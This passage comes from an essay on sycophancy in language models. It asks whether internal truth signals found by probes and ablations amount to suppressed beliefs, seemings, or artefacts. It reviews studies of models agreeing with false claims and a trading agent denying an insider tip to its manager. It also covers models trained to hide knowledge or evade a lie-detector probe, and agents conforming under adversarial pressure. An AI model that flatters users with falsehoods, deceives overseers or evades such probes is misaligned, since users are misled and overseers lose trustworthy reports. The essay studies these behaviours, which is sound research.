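Pandey then ablated the 13 shared heads, setting them to zero to see what changed. Gemma-2-2B agreed with 81% of false claims, up from 28%, while its accuracy on the plain statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey infers that the heads control deference and not knowledge. If the heads carried the model's only record of what is false, its accuracy on the plain statements should have fallen, so the model must have another way of judging those statements.

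The shared heads are also not individually essential in the largest models. Replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages affected sycophancy no more than doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundant pathways in large models. But sycophancy did rise when Pandey removed the part of each hidden state that lay along the direction from the average hidden state for right users to the average for wrong users. It rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B.

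### Retraining and matters of opinion

If the signal and the answer come from separate processes, training might change one without the other. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same base model and differ only in their later training. Pandey found that the newer version was far less sycophantic but had nearly as many shared heads:

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 39% | 3.5% |
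| Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in sycophancy after removing the direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Pandey also trained two smaller models to be less sycophantic, using pairs of replies in which the better one corrected the user's mistakes and endorsed the user's correct answers. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained to distinguish wrong users from right ones still distinguished false statements from true ones almost as well as before. Its AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with randomly shuffled preferences changed the AUC by at most 0.002. The retraining that turned Mistral-7B into the model Zephyr made sycophancy 3.6 times as common, again with little change in the similarity of the two rankings.

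The override view predicts this independence. However, almost any account would predict that the signal survives training against sycophancy, because a model that has learned to correct only mistaken users still has to distinguish them from users who are right. The Zephyr case is stronger evidence, because the shared heads remained even though false answers became more common.

The factual signal is not simply a signal of disagreement in general. As a control, Pandey used claims with no factual answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." Some of the same heads ranked highly, but their output pointed in a different direction. The cosine between the opinion and factual directions was always within 0.14 of zero, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Switching off the heads common to all three tasks changed opinion-agreement only slightly, raising it in some models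 and lowering it in others.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to distinguish replies that gave in to the user from those that did not, and got more mixed results. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual disputes also worked on opinions, with an AUC of 0.91, and the directions for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was only 0.61 and the cosine similarity was −0.11. These results need not conflict with Pandey's, because Pandey's direction concerns whether the user is right rather than whether the model gave in. A model could assess facts and opinions differently and still give in on both in the same way.

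### Where the user's opinion takes over

The word "override" suggests that the model first settles on the right answer and then loses it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, followed this process layer by layer. They gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice exam questions, preceded by a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. On average the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. (That figure includes questions a model would have got wrong anyway.)

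At each layer, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to obtain a score l for each of the four options, then rescaled the scores:

decision score of x = (l_x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

An option scores 1 if it currently ranks first and 0 if it ranks last. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct option nor the user's had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. The results with and without the user's remark diverged between layers 16 and 19. The correct option pulled ahead without the remark, while the user's option pulled ahead with it and was dominant from about layer 19.

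Wang and colleagues note that when the user had stated an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. The opinion prevented that preference from forming, so this is not quite an override, despite the paper's title. By contrast, when GPT-J was given false examples, a better answer was present in the middle layers and then lost.

They also swapped hidden states between the two conditions. Inserting states from the neutral prompt into the opinion prompt reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced sycophancy. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, where it comes close to replacing the answer itself, so the result is weak evidence about how the answer arose.

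*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* locates the influence of the user's opinion more precisely. The experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly on their own but wrongly after the user gave an opinion. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the neutral run into the opinion run, one layer at a time, to see when this restored the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it began to at about layer 12. But the model does not retrieve its answer until layer 17, which the researchers confirmed by swapping the letters attached to the options in prompts with no opinion.

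Information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model has retrieved an answer, and it then influences which one the model retrieves. Late heads that carried the correct option in the neutral run carried the user's option in the opinion run. Switching off a small set of the earlier heads that bring in the opinion removed most of the sycophancy, with little loss of accuracy on neutral prompts.

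In these multiple-choice experiments, then, the model may have no fully formed correct answer for a later process to override. That is compatible with Pandey's truth signal, because a model could register that option B is wrong without having retrieved option D. The logit lens would also miss a signal that is not yet in the form of an answer. Pandey's prompts require the model to judge whether a single claim is correct, which depends more on evaluating the claim than on retrieving an alternative.

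A vaguer challenge seems to work differently. When the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just 4 of the 10 most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This looks much more like an override. But on all these trials the correct answer was also the model's first reply, which was still in the conversation, so the heads may have been tracking that reply rather than the truth.

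### Pleasing the user or taking in information

The cause of the override is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues found 13.6% more sycophancy on average when the opinion was in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt attributed it to someone else ("they believe"). Claimed expertise made little difference, since calling the user a beginner or an advanced expert changed no model's rate by more than 4.4%. This looks like deference to whoever is speaking, because a model weighing testimony should have given more weight to the expert.

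*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presents evidence against this view. Models often shifted towards a false claim when the prompt attributed it to a source other than the user. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, the models' answers agreed with the source more often. An intervention that made the models less sycophantic also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The paper concludes that much sycophancy is a general tendency to adopt information from the prompt.

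If that is right, the model may be revising its answer in response to what it treats as evidence, without a separate tendency to please the user. A truth signal could still remain after the revision, but its mismatch with the output would look less like suppressed knowledge and more like information from the prompt outweighing information from training.

### Shared heads with different directions

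Pandey's overlap seems to conflict with *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. The paper tested two small models by expressing mild doubt after a correct answer, and trained a probe on each attention head to detect whether the model gave in. Pushing the most informative heads away from sycophancy reduced the share of correct answers the models abandoned, from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

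They then compared their directions with "truthful" directions from earlier research. Only about a third of the top 32 heads were the same, and the average cosine was −0.22. Pushing along the truthful directions made the first and second answers more accurate but did not reduce how often the model backed down. They concluded that accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

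Two tasks can share heads without sharing directions, because Pandey's ranking uses only the length of the difference in a head's output. Suppose a head's output differs by (4, 0) between false and true claims in one task and by (0, 4) in another. Both differences have length 4, so the head ranks equally high in both tasks, but the directions are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. In Pandey's data, the average cosine between the directions for sycophancy and plain statements was between 0.43 and 0.81 across the 20 most important heads, and a few heads had negative values.

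The studies also measured different things. Pandey's sycophancy direction separates cases where the user is wrong from cases where the user is right, while the earlier study's direction separates cases where the model gave in from cases where it stood firm. Pandey attributes the weaker overlap in the earlier study to differences in prompt format, but the difference in what the directions represent seems at least as important.

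The override view requires the direction that represents "this claim is false" to differ from the direction that represents "disagree". If they were the same, a hidden state could not strongly represent the claim as false while favouring agreement.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, or 6, and the reply repeats the number. They kept only questions that the model answered confidently and consistently under neutral conditions, and read the hidden states at the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to 0.07, though the directions partly realigned from about layer 35.

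On a set of questions about common misconceptions, adding or subtracting the direction for false agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by 2.9 to 4.5 percentage points, but changed how often it agreed with true claims by no more than 0.2 points. So false and true agreement do not come from a single overactive "agree" feature.

The result is weaker evidence about what happens before the model agrees. The replies used to find the directions came from templates, and when the model wrote its own replies, it almost never agreed with the false claims. The hidden states may therefore reflect how the model processes a false sentence already in its context.

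### Whether the signal pulls towards the true answer

A persistent seeming inclines a person to accept what seems true, even if she resists. If a model has something similar, its truth signal should raise the score of the true answer, and weakening that signal should make the model more likely to agree with a false claim. Gemma-2-2B's increase from 28% to 81% fits this prediction well.

Pandey repeated the ablation in other models and measured the change in the logit margin, which here means the score for agreeing minus the score for disagreeing. As a control, Pandey switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads with outputs of similar strength.

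| Model | Change after removing shared heads | Change after removing control heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In five of the six models, disabling the heads shifted the model towards agreement, so the heads had been pushing against it. In Mistral the effect was barely larger than in the control. The direction associated with false claims also seems to push against agreement. When Pandey converted it into output scores in Gemma, one end favoured words such as "neither" and "none", and the other favoured "yup" and "agreed".

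Qwen3-8B is the exception. It agreed with every false claim in the test, and removing the shared heads reduced its sycophancy by 61 percentage points, so the heads contributed to agreement in that model. A further experiment suggests that they can do so in other models too. Pandey switched off all the attention heads and restored the shared ones in order of importance. With two heads restored, Gemma-2-2B agreed with 58% of false claims, compared with 32% when intact. With one restored, Phi-4 agreed with 41%, compared with 1% when intact. A model with almost no working attention is very unusual, so these figures may be weak evidence about normal operation. Still, the heads evidently do more than carry a truth signal, so removing them does not test the effect of that signal alone.

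A second problem is that Gemma's sycophancy rose because the model began to agree in cases where it had previously disagreed. In those cases the truth signal, if that is what the heads carried, had already prevailed. The override view is about the other 28% of cases, in which the model agreed from the start, so ablation could not switch its answer to agreement. One would have to check whether ablation increases the margin in favour of agreeing in those cases, but Pandey's average margins combine both kinds of case.

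*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports a possible sign of conflict when models are sycophantic. It studies models that write out their reasoning, and looks for the sentences that commit them to an answer. In all four models tested, a probe identified these sentences more easily when they led to sycophancy than when they led to a correct answer, by 3.1 to 6.3 percentage points in three models and 13.5 in the fourth. The paper's hypothesis is that the model has to suppress its knowledge of the right answer, and that this leaves a trace. If so, the more confident the model is of the right answer when not under pressure, the stronger the trace should be. Until someone confirms this, the trace could equally come from whatever process favours the user's answer, without any conflict.

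### Whether the signal coexists with the false answer

The measured lines still look unequal while the viewer denies that they are. A signal in a middle layer might not coexist with the model's answer in this way. Suppose a shop's till adds up a basket of goods to £40, subtracts a £10 voucher and prints £30. The £40 was a step towards the £30 and does not conflict with it. Similarly, a middle layer could favour disagreement and later layers could take the user's opinion into account, all within one calculation whose only result is "yes".

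The step and the result both occur in the same context as the answer, so reading the signal there does not settle this. The structure of the network does not settle it either, because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, and a later layer can either preserve an earlier result or cancel it.

Pandey used the logit lens to look directly for signs that models register the truth and later override it. For each of three models, Pandey measured the gap at each layer between prompts on which the model agreed with a wrong user and prompts on which it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at layer 19 of 26, where it was 127% larger than at the final layer. In Mistral-7B, the peak was 89% larger than the final value. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer.

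Pandey interprets the middle peak as a sign that the model computes the right answer and later overrides it, and suggests that in large models this process is spread across many layers. On that interpretation, the evidence for two successive stages is clearest in the smallest model and absent in the largest. But three models from three different families are weak evidence for a claim about size.

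The measure is also hard to interpret because it is the difference between two groups of prompts. A peak in the middle layers means that the groups differ most there, which does not imply that the model was leaning towards the right answer on the prompts where it went on to agree. If the model had registered the error equally in both groups, we would expect the groups to look similar in the middle layers and separate later.

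Better evidence of coexistence would be a signal that is still readable at the end of the computation. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, though not one involving sycophancy. The task had competing variables and about 50 possible answers. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. The paper describes the information as present but not used. This information coexists with the false answer, but if the model makes no use of it, it does not incline the model toward the right one.

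The most suggestive evidence that a model still registers the truth when it agrees with a mistaken user comes from Qwen3-8B. Pandey trained a probe to distinguish wrong users from right ones at layer 30 of 36, at the last token before the model's reply. The probe then separated false from true plain statements with an AUC of 0.85. Qwen agreed with every false claim in the test, so it almost certainly agreed with nearly all the false claims the probe was trained on. This means that shortly before Qwen agrees with a user, its hidden state still differs depending on whether the user is right, and the difference resembles the one between true and false statements. But Qwen is also the only model that failed the test of pull, because removing the shared heads made sycophancy less common.

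## The view that the internal signal is a belief and the answer is a lie, compliance or a role

On this view, the truth signal is the model's belief, and the stated answer is a speech act that does not express it. A language model that agrees with a mistaken user may be like the passenger who told her son, just to please him, that her train was moving.

On this view, the model would resemble a liar, a conformist or an actor more than someone looking at an illusion. The viewer of the Müller-Lyer lines has rejected the way they look, whereas a liar still holds her opinion when she states a different one. The attention heads in Pandey's paper fit either description, since a liar also registers the truth before saying something else.

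### Four conditions for a belief

Anyone who holds this view needs a reason to call the signal a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for belief, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The conditions are meant to identify an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

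Accuracy means that the tag is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with remarks about the rain or the chairs in the room before moving on to topics like monetary policy. A test of a model should likewise use settled facts, such as the location of Paris. If the model has beliefs at all, true ones should partly explain why it performs so well.

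Coherence requires the tag to treat related sentences consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. The same consistency should extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

Uniformity means that one way of reading the tag works across subjects. A direction fails this condition if it separates true from false statements about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities, or if it reverses when the subject changes. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is partly for the researcher's benefit. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of them.

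Use means that the tag influences the output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it recommends the newspaper instead. The advice gets worse in the way one would expect if an adviser lost that belief.

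The conditions grew out of the two philosophers' earlier doubts about probes as lie detectors. They had added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", to Azaria and Mitchell's data. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when their training included other negated sentences.

Better data would fix some of this, but Herrmann and Levinstein also have an objection of principle. Researchers can train probes only on sentences whose truth is settled, and over such sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to check online. Burns and colleagues' method, which needs no labels, avoids that restriction but has a similar problem. It looks for scores that behave like probabilities across a sentence and its negation, and too many properties do. For any sentence x,

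Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1.

A probe could therefore give perfectly consistent scores while partly tracking common opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for all four conditions because neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, using probes trained on the models' hidden states and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support the view that models can have attitudes such as belief, at least on theories that identify a mental state by the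 role it plays.

This is good support for calling the signal a belief, although moderate coherence leaves some doubt about what the model believes in a given case. The result on use suggests that the signal guides behaviour in general, but it may still have little influence when a user insists on a mistake.

The use condition does not require a model to say what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceiver also does better with true beliefs. For example, someone who wants to misdirect a traveller has to know the right way. So a signal can count as a belief even though the model's answer contradicts it.

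### What a lie requires

In the thin sense used so far, a lie is an insincere assertion, so a model with a true belief lies whenever it asserts the opposite. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit more narrowly, as misrepresenting what the system knows with the intent both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective.

A suspicious output is not enough to show an intent to deceive. Consider a program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it prints that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the second whether it prints that it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and keep quiet. This reads like a plan to deceive, but nothing in the program makes silence more likely because of its effect on anyone.

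Shkolnikov also warns against treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice, an error about timing called deferred commitment. In the experiment, the prompt told a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When the experimenter later asked which it had chosen, the model named one. Its answers varied across the ten options even though every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the particular choice cannot have existed beforehand for the model to conceal.

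The same models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, could stick to a secret choice if they had one. When the prompt stated that the choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

Deferred commitment makes a model's confessions unreliable. Suppose a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then, when the user asks what it really thought, replies that it knew the answer was Canberra. The reply comes from a new computation on a longer text, so it is poor evidence of what the model represented when it agreed. A truth probe avoids this problem because it can read the hidden state before the model answers. A fact also differs from a secret choice, because a model that reliably answers "Canberra" to a neutral question stored that information during training, whereas nothing settles in advance which of the ten options it will name.

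Random sampling can also produce a false answer when the model scores the true one higher. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, the prompt contained an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. In many cases the sampling rule excluded the false answer. Where it did not, about one response in five was false. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model prefers to agree with a user should therefore check the logit margin as well as the answer.

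Even a model that prefers the false answer may just be making an ordinary mistake. To test whether the preference depended on misleading someone, Shkolnikov used a story in which a trading system acts on an insider tip and then reports to its manager, Amy. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot mislead her. When she did not know, the models' preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on wording, at 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

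So whether a listener can be misled affects which answer these models prefer, an effect the coin-tossing program could never show. But it was much less clear whose aim the denial served. Telling the system to maximise returns made it more inclined to deny the tip, even when denial would forfeit the gains. The preference for denial was also 48 points higher in Gemma and 24 points higher in Qwen when the prompt supplied the tactic of hiding the source than when it supplied only a goal and a motive. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments identifies a deceptive objective of the model's own.

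A matching test of sycophancy would vary whether agreement could mislead the user. For example, the user could be a quizmaster who obviously knows the right answer but proposes a false one. If the model agreed just as often, an aim to mislead could not explain its agreement, which would be closer to a white lie. This result seems more likely, because a sycophantic model usually leaves users with a mistake they already had.

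### A concealed-information test

Police examiners have a way of looking for guilty knowledge without a confession. They show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and measure whether the suspect responds more strongly to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this to multiple-choice questions. From questions that a model answers correctly when nothing prompts it to conceal, Dingeto computes a direction

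w = average of (hidden state for the correct option − mean hidden state for the wrong options).

For a new question, each option j gets the score x_j·w, where x_j is the hidden state at the option's last token. The highest-scoring option is the one the model "recognises". With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Condition | Correct option recognised | Same measure on questions the model does not know |
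|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer falsely | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Gemma-2-9B trained to hide its knowledge | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B locked with a password by other researchers | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B after training to remove the knowledge | 39% (85% before) | 35% |

The test therefore separates a model that hides an answer from one that has lost it, although both give the same wrong reply.

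Dingeto also ruled out the possibility that the recognition score reverses the answer the model is about to give, which would reveal the truth behind a lie when there are only two options. A probe that did this scored 98.5% on lies, but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on concealed ones. The recognition score passed the same check. The recognition direction also has some influence on the answer. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This does not establish that the model needs the direction, and when Dingeto trained a model to evade the test, its recognition score fell to the level for questions whose answers it didn't know.

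These models are the best candidates for the liar's position, because an instruction or special training gave them a reason to conceal what they would otherwise have answered. A user who is mistaken gives no such instruction. The forensic comparison also leaves open whether recognizing a statement means believing it. If an examiner showed Bealer the set axiom among dull falsehoods, he might respond to it most strongly because it still seems true to him, though he doesn't believe it. Dingeto's test is good evidence of retained information, but it cannot distinguish a belief from a seeming.

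### Conformists who still see the right line

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which Solomon Asch asked groups of male students to say which of three lines was as long as a standard line. In each group, all but one of the students were working for Asch, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch reported that 123 students facing a united majority gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of these trials, though about a quarter of them never gave in. When one other member of the group answered truthfully, the students made about a quarter as many errors.

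Asch interviewed the students afterwards and distinguished three ways of yielding. A few showed a distortion of perception and reported that the majority's line had looked right to them. Most of those who yielded showed a distortion of judgement. They saw that the majority's line did not match but concluded that their own eyesight was at fault. Others showed a distortion of action. They remained sure of what they saw but gave the wrong answer to avoid standing out.

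Only distortion of action fits the view that a sycophantic model privately believes the truth. Distortion of judgement is more interesting for the comparison with seemings, because the lines still look to the student the way they really are, but what other people say has led him to believe otherwise. This reverses the Müller-Lyer illusion, since the appearance is correct and the belief is false. A model that treats the user's opinion as evidence could work the same way. Its truth signal would correspond to how the lines look to the student, and its "yes" would be sincere.

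Jane Risen describes another way of giving in, which she calls acquiescence: people sometimes notice that an intuition is faulty and go along with it anyway. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016), she argued that noticing a faulty intuition and correcting it are separate steps, although many psychologists had assumed that people who did the first would do the second. For instance, people may win a prize by drawing a red bean from either a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a large one with 9 in 100. Some choose the large bowl because it contains more red beans, although they know the odds are worse.

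A model that registers a user's error and agrees anyway would also be noticing an error without correcting it. However, the person at the bowls gives in to her own mistaken intuition, while the model's internal signal is correct and the mistake comes from the user. Acquiescence explains how someone can fail to act on what she knows, but it does not give the model a false intuition of its own.

### Asking the agents in private

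Asking for answers in private should help to separate Asch's cases. A student who yields only to avoid standing out has no reason to write the wrong answer on a slip of paper that the group will never see, but one who has lost faith in his eyesight will still write it. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on language models in *Believed but Not Said*. Ten copies of a model, each with its own persona, discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them kept arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the remaining agents for its answer in a separate exchange that the group could not see.

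With no adversary, 0.6% of the agents ended with the false answer in private. One adversary raised this to 44.8% and three to 60.5%. With three adversaries, the agents' private answer was false in 51.6% of turns, but they endorsed the false claim in the discussion in only 19.7%. Pure compliance, in which an agent agrees in public but dissents in private, was very rare. Agents whose private answer was true publicly endorsed the false claim in only 2.3% of turns.

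The private question asked agents to draw on both their knowledge and the discussion, so a false answer might only have summarised what the others had written. Huang and colleagues therefore asked again, this time for the agent's own view. Of the false private answers, 86.4% stayed false and 9.1% became true. The result was the same when the prompt hid which earlier messages were the agent's own, so the agents were not just trying to be consistent with what they had said before. They could also tell their own view from the group's conclusion, since in 13.7% of cases an agent gave the true answer for the first and the false answer for the second.

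Ignorance does not explain the pattern either. Two models each answered 85% of one set of questions correctly before any discussion. After a discussion with three adversaries, one model gave the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and the other did so on 80%.

These results count against the idea that a model privately keeps a true belief and merely says what those around it want to hear. In one exchange, the agents discussed where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer is Amsterdam, and the adversaries argued for Orchies. An agent called Grace only hedged in the discussion, but in private it answered Orchies, "despite many sources incorrectly stating Amsterdam". The correct answer was still available to Grace, which dismissed it as an error. That looks much more like Asch's distorted judgement than like saying something false out of politeness.

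However, the test measured only behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared public and private answers, which are both outputs, and did not read the models' hidden states. A truth probe might have scored Amsterdam highest throughout. The private exchange was also not fully private, because the prompt still contained the last five rounds of discussion, including the adversaries' arguments. The finding counts against a true belief that the model states once its answer is private, but it does not rule out a true signal that never reaches the output. Three agents repeating a claim for 16 rounds also put much more pressure on a model than a single remark from a user.

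Public agreement may affect the answer an agent later gives in private. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the falsehood gave it in private afterwards, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Agents that were already wavering may have been more likely to endorse the falsehood, so this difference does not establish that endorsing it led to the change.

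### Playing a character and being one

Perhaps a model that agrees about Sydney is playing an agreeable assistant, and is no more lying or conforming than an actor who says he is the Prince of Denmark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters in this way. The text that opens a conversation sets up a character, and the model continues as such a character plausibly would. The user's messages can change the character as the conversation develops.

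The model does not commit itself to one character in advance. If a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot and asks it at the end to reveal the object, it names something consistent with its answers. If the user asks it to generate that reply again, it may name something else. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model maintains a range of possible objects, and likewise a range of possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows. (Shkolnikov's experiment with secret choices makes the same observation under stricter control.)

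They apply this to false statements. A person may say something false because she believes it, because she wants to deceive, or because she tends to make things up. In their view, only the last applies literally to a chatbot, because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may say that France are the champions. It is playing a knowledgeable person in 2018. A truth signal formed from the same old data would presumably favour France too, so this is not a dissociation. In the Sydney case, the model would be playing a character who defers to the user, and it could still have the right answer available for other roles.

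But this account supports the actor comparison only in part, because an actor has beliefs of his own behind the performance, and Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model does. They describe it as role-play "all the way down". The truth signal would then be information that helps the model play various parts, such as an expert or a fool, and not anyone's real opinion. According to Dung and Thormann (2026), role-play theories generally let us describe the output in terms that suit a character, while holding that the model itself lacks genuine mental states.

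The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the comparison with acting. In a debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he argues that Claude, Anthropic's model, "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". An actor can play a doctor without having a doctor's opinions or being able to treat anyone, but to realise a character is to have the character's dispositions. Jack Lindsey replied with the case of a transcript in which the model writes John F. Kennedy's lines. It sounds odd to say that the model realises Kennedy, but if it is only playing him, something has to explain why the assistant is different. One possible answer is that training makes the assistant's dispositions far more stable than Kennedy's, though that would be a difference of degree.

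In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to the chatbots we talk to, and identifies each chatbot with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If a model realises the assistant in this way, the "yes" about Sydney is the assistant's own assertion, not a role played by something with a different opinion. An internal truth signal that contradicts the answer would then be either a belief the assistant disregards or a state short of belief.

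Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, give characters a more independent existence. They imagine two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, one of them as a queen. The queen has no mind, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. They argue that in a conversation with a language model, by contrast, attributing beliefs to the character may be the most efficient way to predict what happens, and that on some theories this is enough for the character to have those beliefs. The beliefs belong to the exchange between user and model and are not inside the network.

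On that account, an assistant that consistently treats Sydney as Australia's capital might believe that it is, whatever a probe detects in the model. The conflict would be between the character and the model that produces it. It would therefore not resemble an illusion, in which one person looking at the measured lines has two conflicting states. Readings from truth probes while a model speaks in persona bear on whether the character and the model do differ in this way.

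### What a belief has to guide

A defender of the comparison with seemings can object to all of these views that beliefs, by definition, guide what people say and do. If a signal marks the claim about Sydney as false, but the model agrees whenever a user makes the claim, the signal guides very little on those occasions. A state that favours the truth but is overridden by someone else's opinion is much like Bealer's seeming, which inclines him towards the set axiom without controlling what he accepts.

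Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give this reply some support. They note that nearly every theory explains belief by a combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive, because it is unclear whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as pursuing goals. Pal (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found that models, even accurate or well-calibrated ones, were moderately inconsistent in how they responded when a user challenged their answers. An accurate signal could therefore meet the definition's requirement for representation but not its requirement for action.

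A liar's beliefs do not guide her assertions either, but they do guide her other actions. A man who assures a buyer that a ladder is sound, and then refuses to climb it, has shown what he believes. Similarly, after a model has agreed that Sydney is the capital, the user could ask it to plan a visit to the Australian parliament. An itinerary for Canberra would suggest that the true belief was still guiding the model and that its earlier "yes" was insincere. An itinerary for Sydney would be harder to interpret, because a careful liar or an actor would also stay consistent. A chatbot without tools can act only by writing, so a belief that does not affect what it writes cannot show in its behavior at all.

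On Quilty-Dunn's theory, someone looking at the measured lines has an automatic belief, so calling the model's signal an automatic belief would not distinguish the model from that person.

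## The view that nothing is withheld: bad thresholds and misread probes

On a deflationary view, the model withholds nothing in many cases of dissociation. This view denies that these cases involve two verdicts, one inside the model and one in its answer, as the override view and the belief view both assume. Sometimes the model's output scores already separate true claims from false ones, and the answers are wrong only because the cut-off is badly placed. In other cases, the probe itself produces the verdict by combining information that the model never combined.

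In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to sort such disagreements. They compared the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to possible answers with those given by a probe. They used "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and did not mean it to imply intent. Such cases were rare on two of the three question sets. Far more often, the probe or the model was unsure. The exception was a set of true and false assertions that the models judged correctly only about half the time, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would change that result.

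The probe and the model also made different mistakes. On science exam questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time. If the probe had extracted all the information the model had computed about the answers, including the model's own probabilities in the average would not have improved accuracy.

### A model that answers YES every time

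In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. In half of the 1,200 items the conclusion followed. In the other half a single change, usually adding or removing a negation, meant that it didn't. The model answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

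Villuri and colleagues trained probes on items from 29 of 30 logical structures at a time and tested them on items from the one left out. The probes reached an AUC of 0.96, so the hidden states differed between valid and invalid conclusions. On this evidence alone, the model might seem to represent the invalid conclusions as invalid and endorse them anyway.

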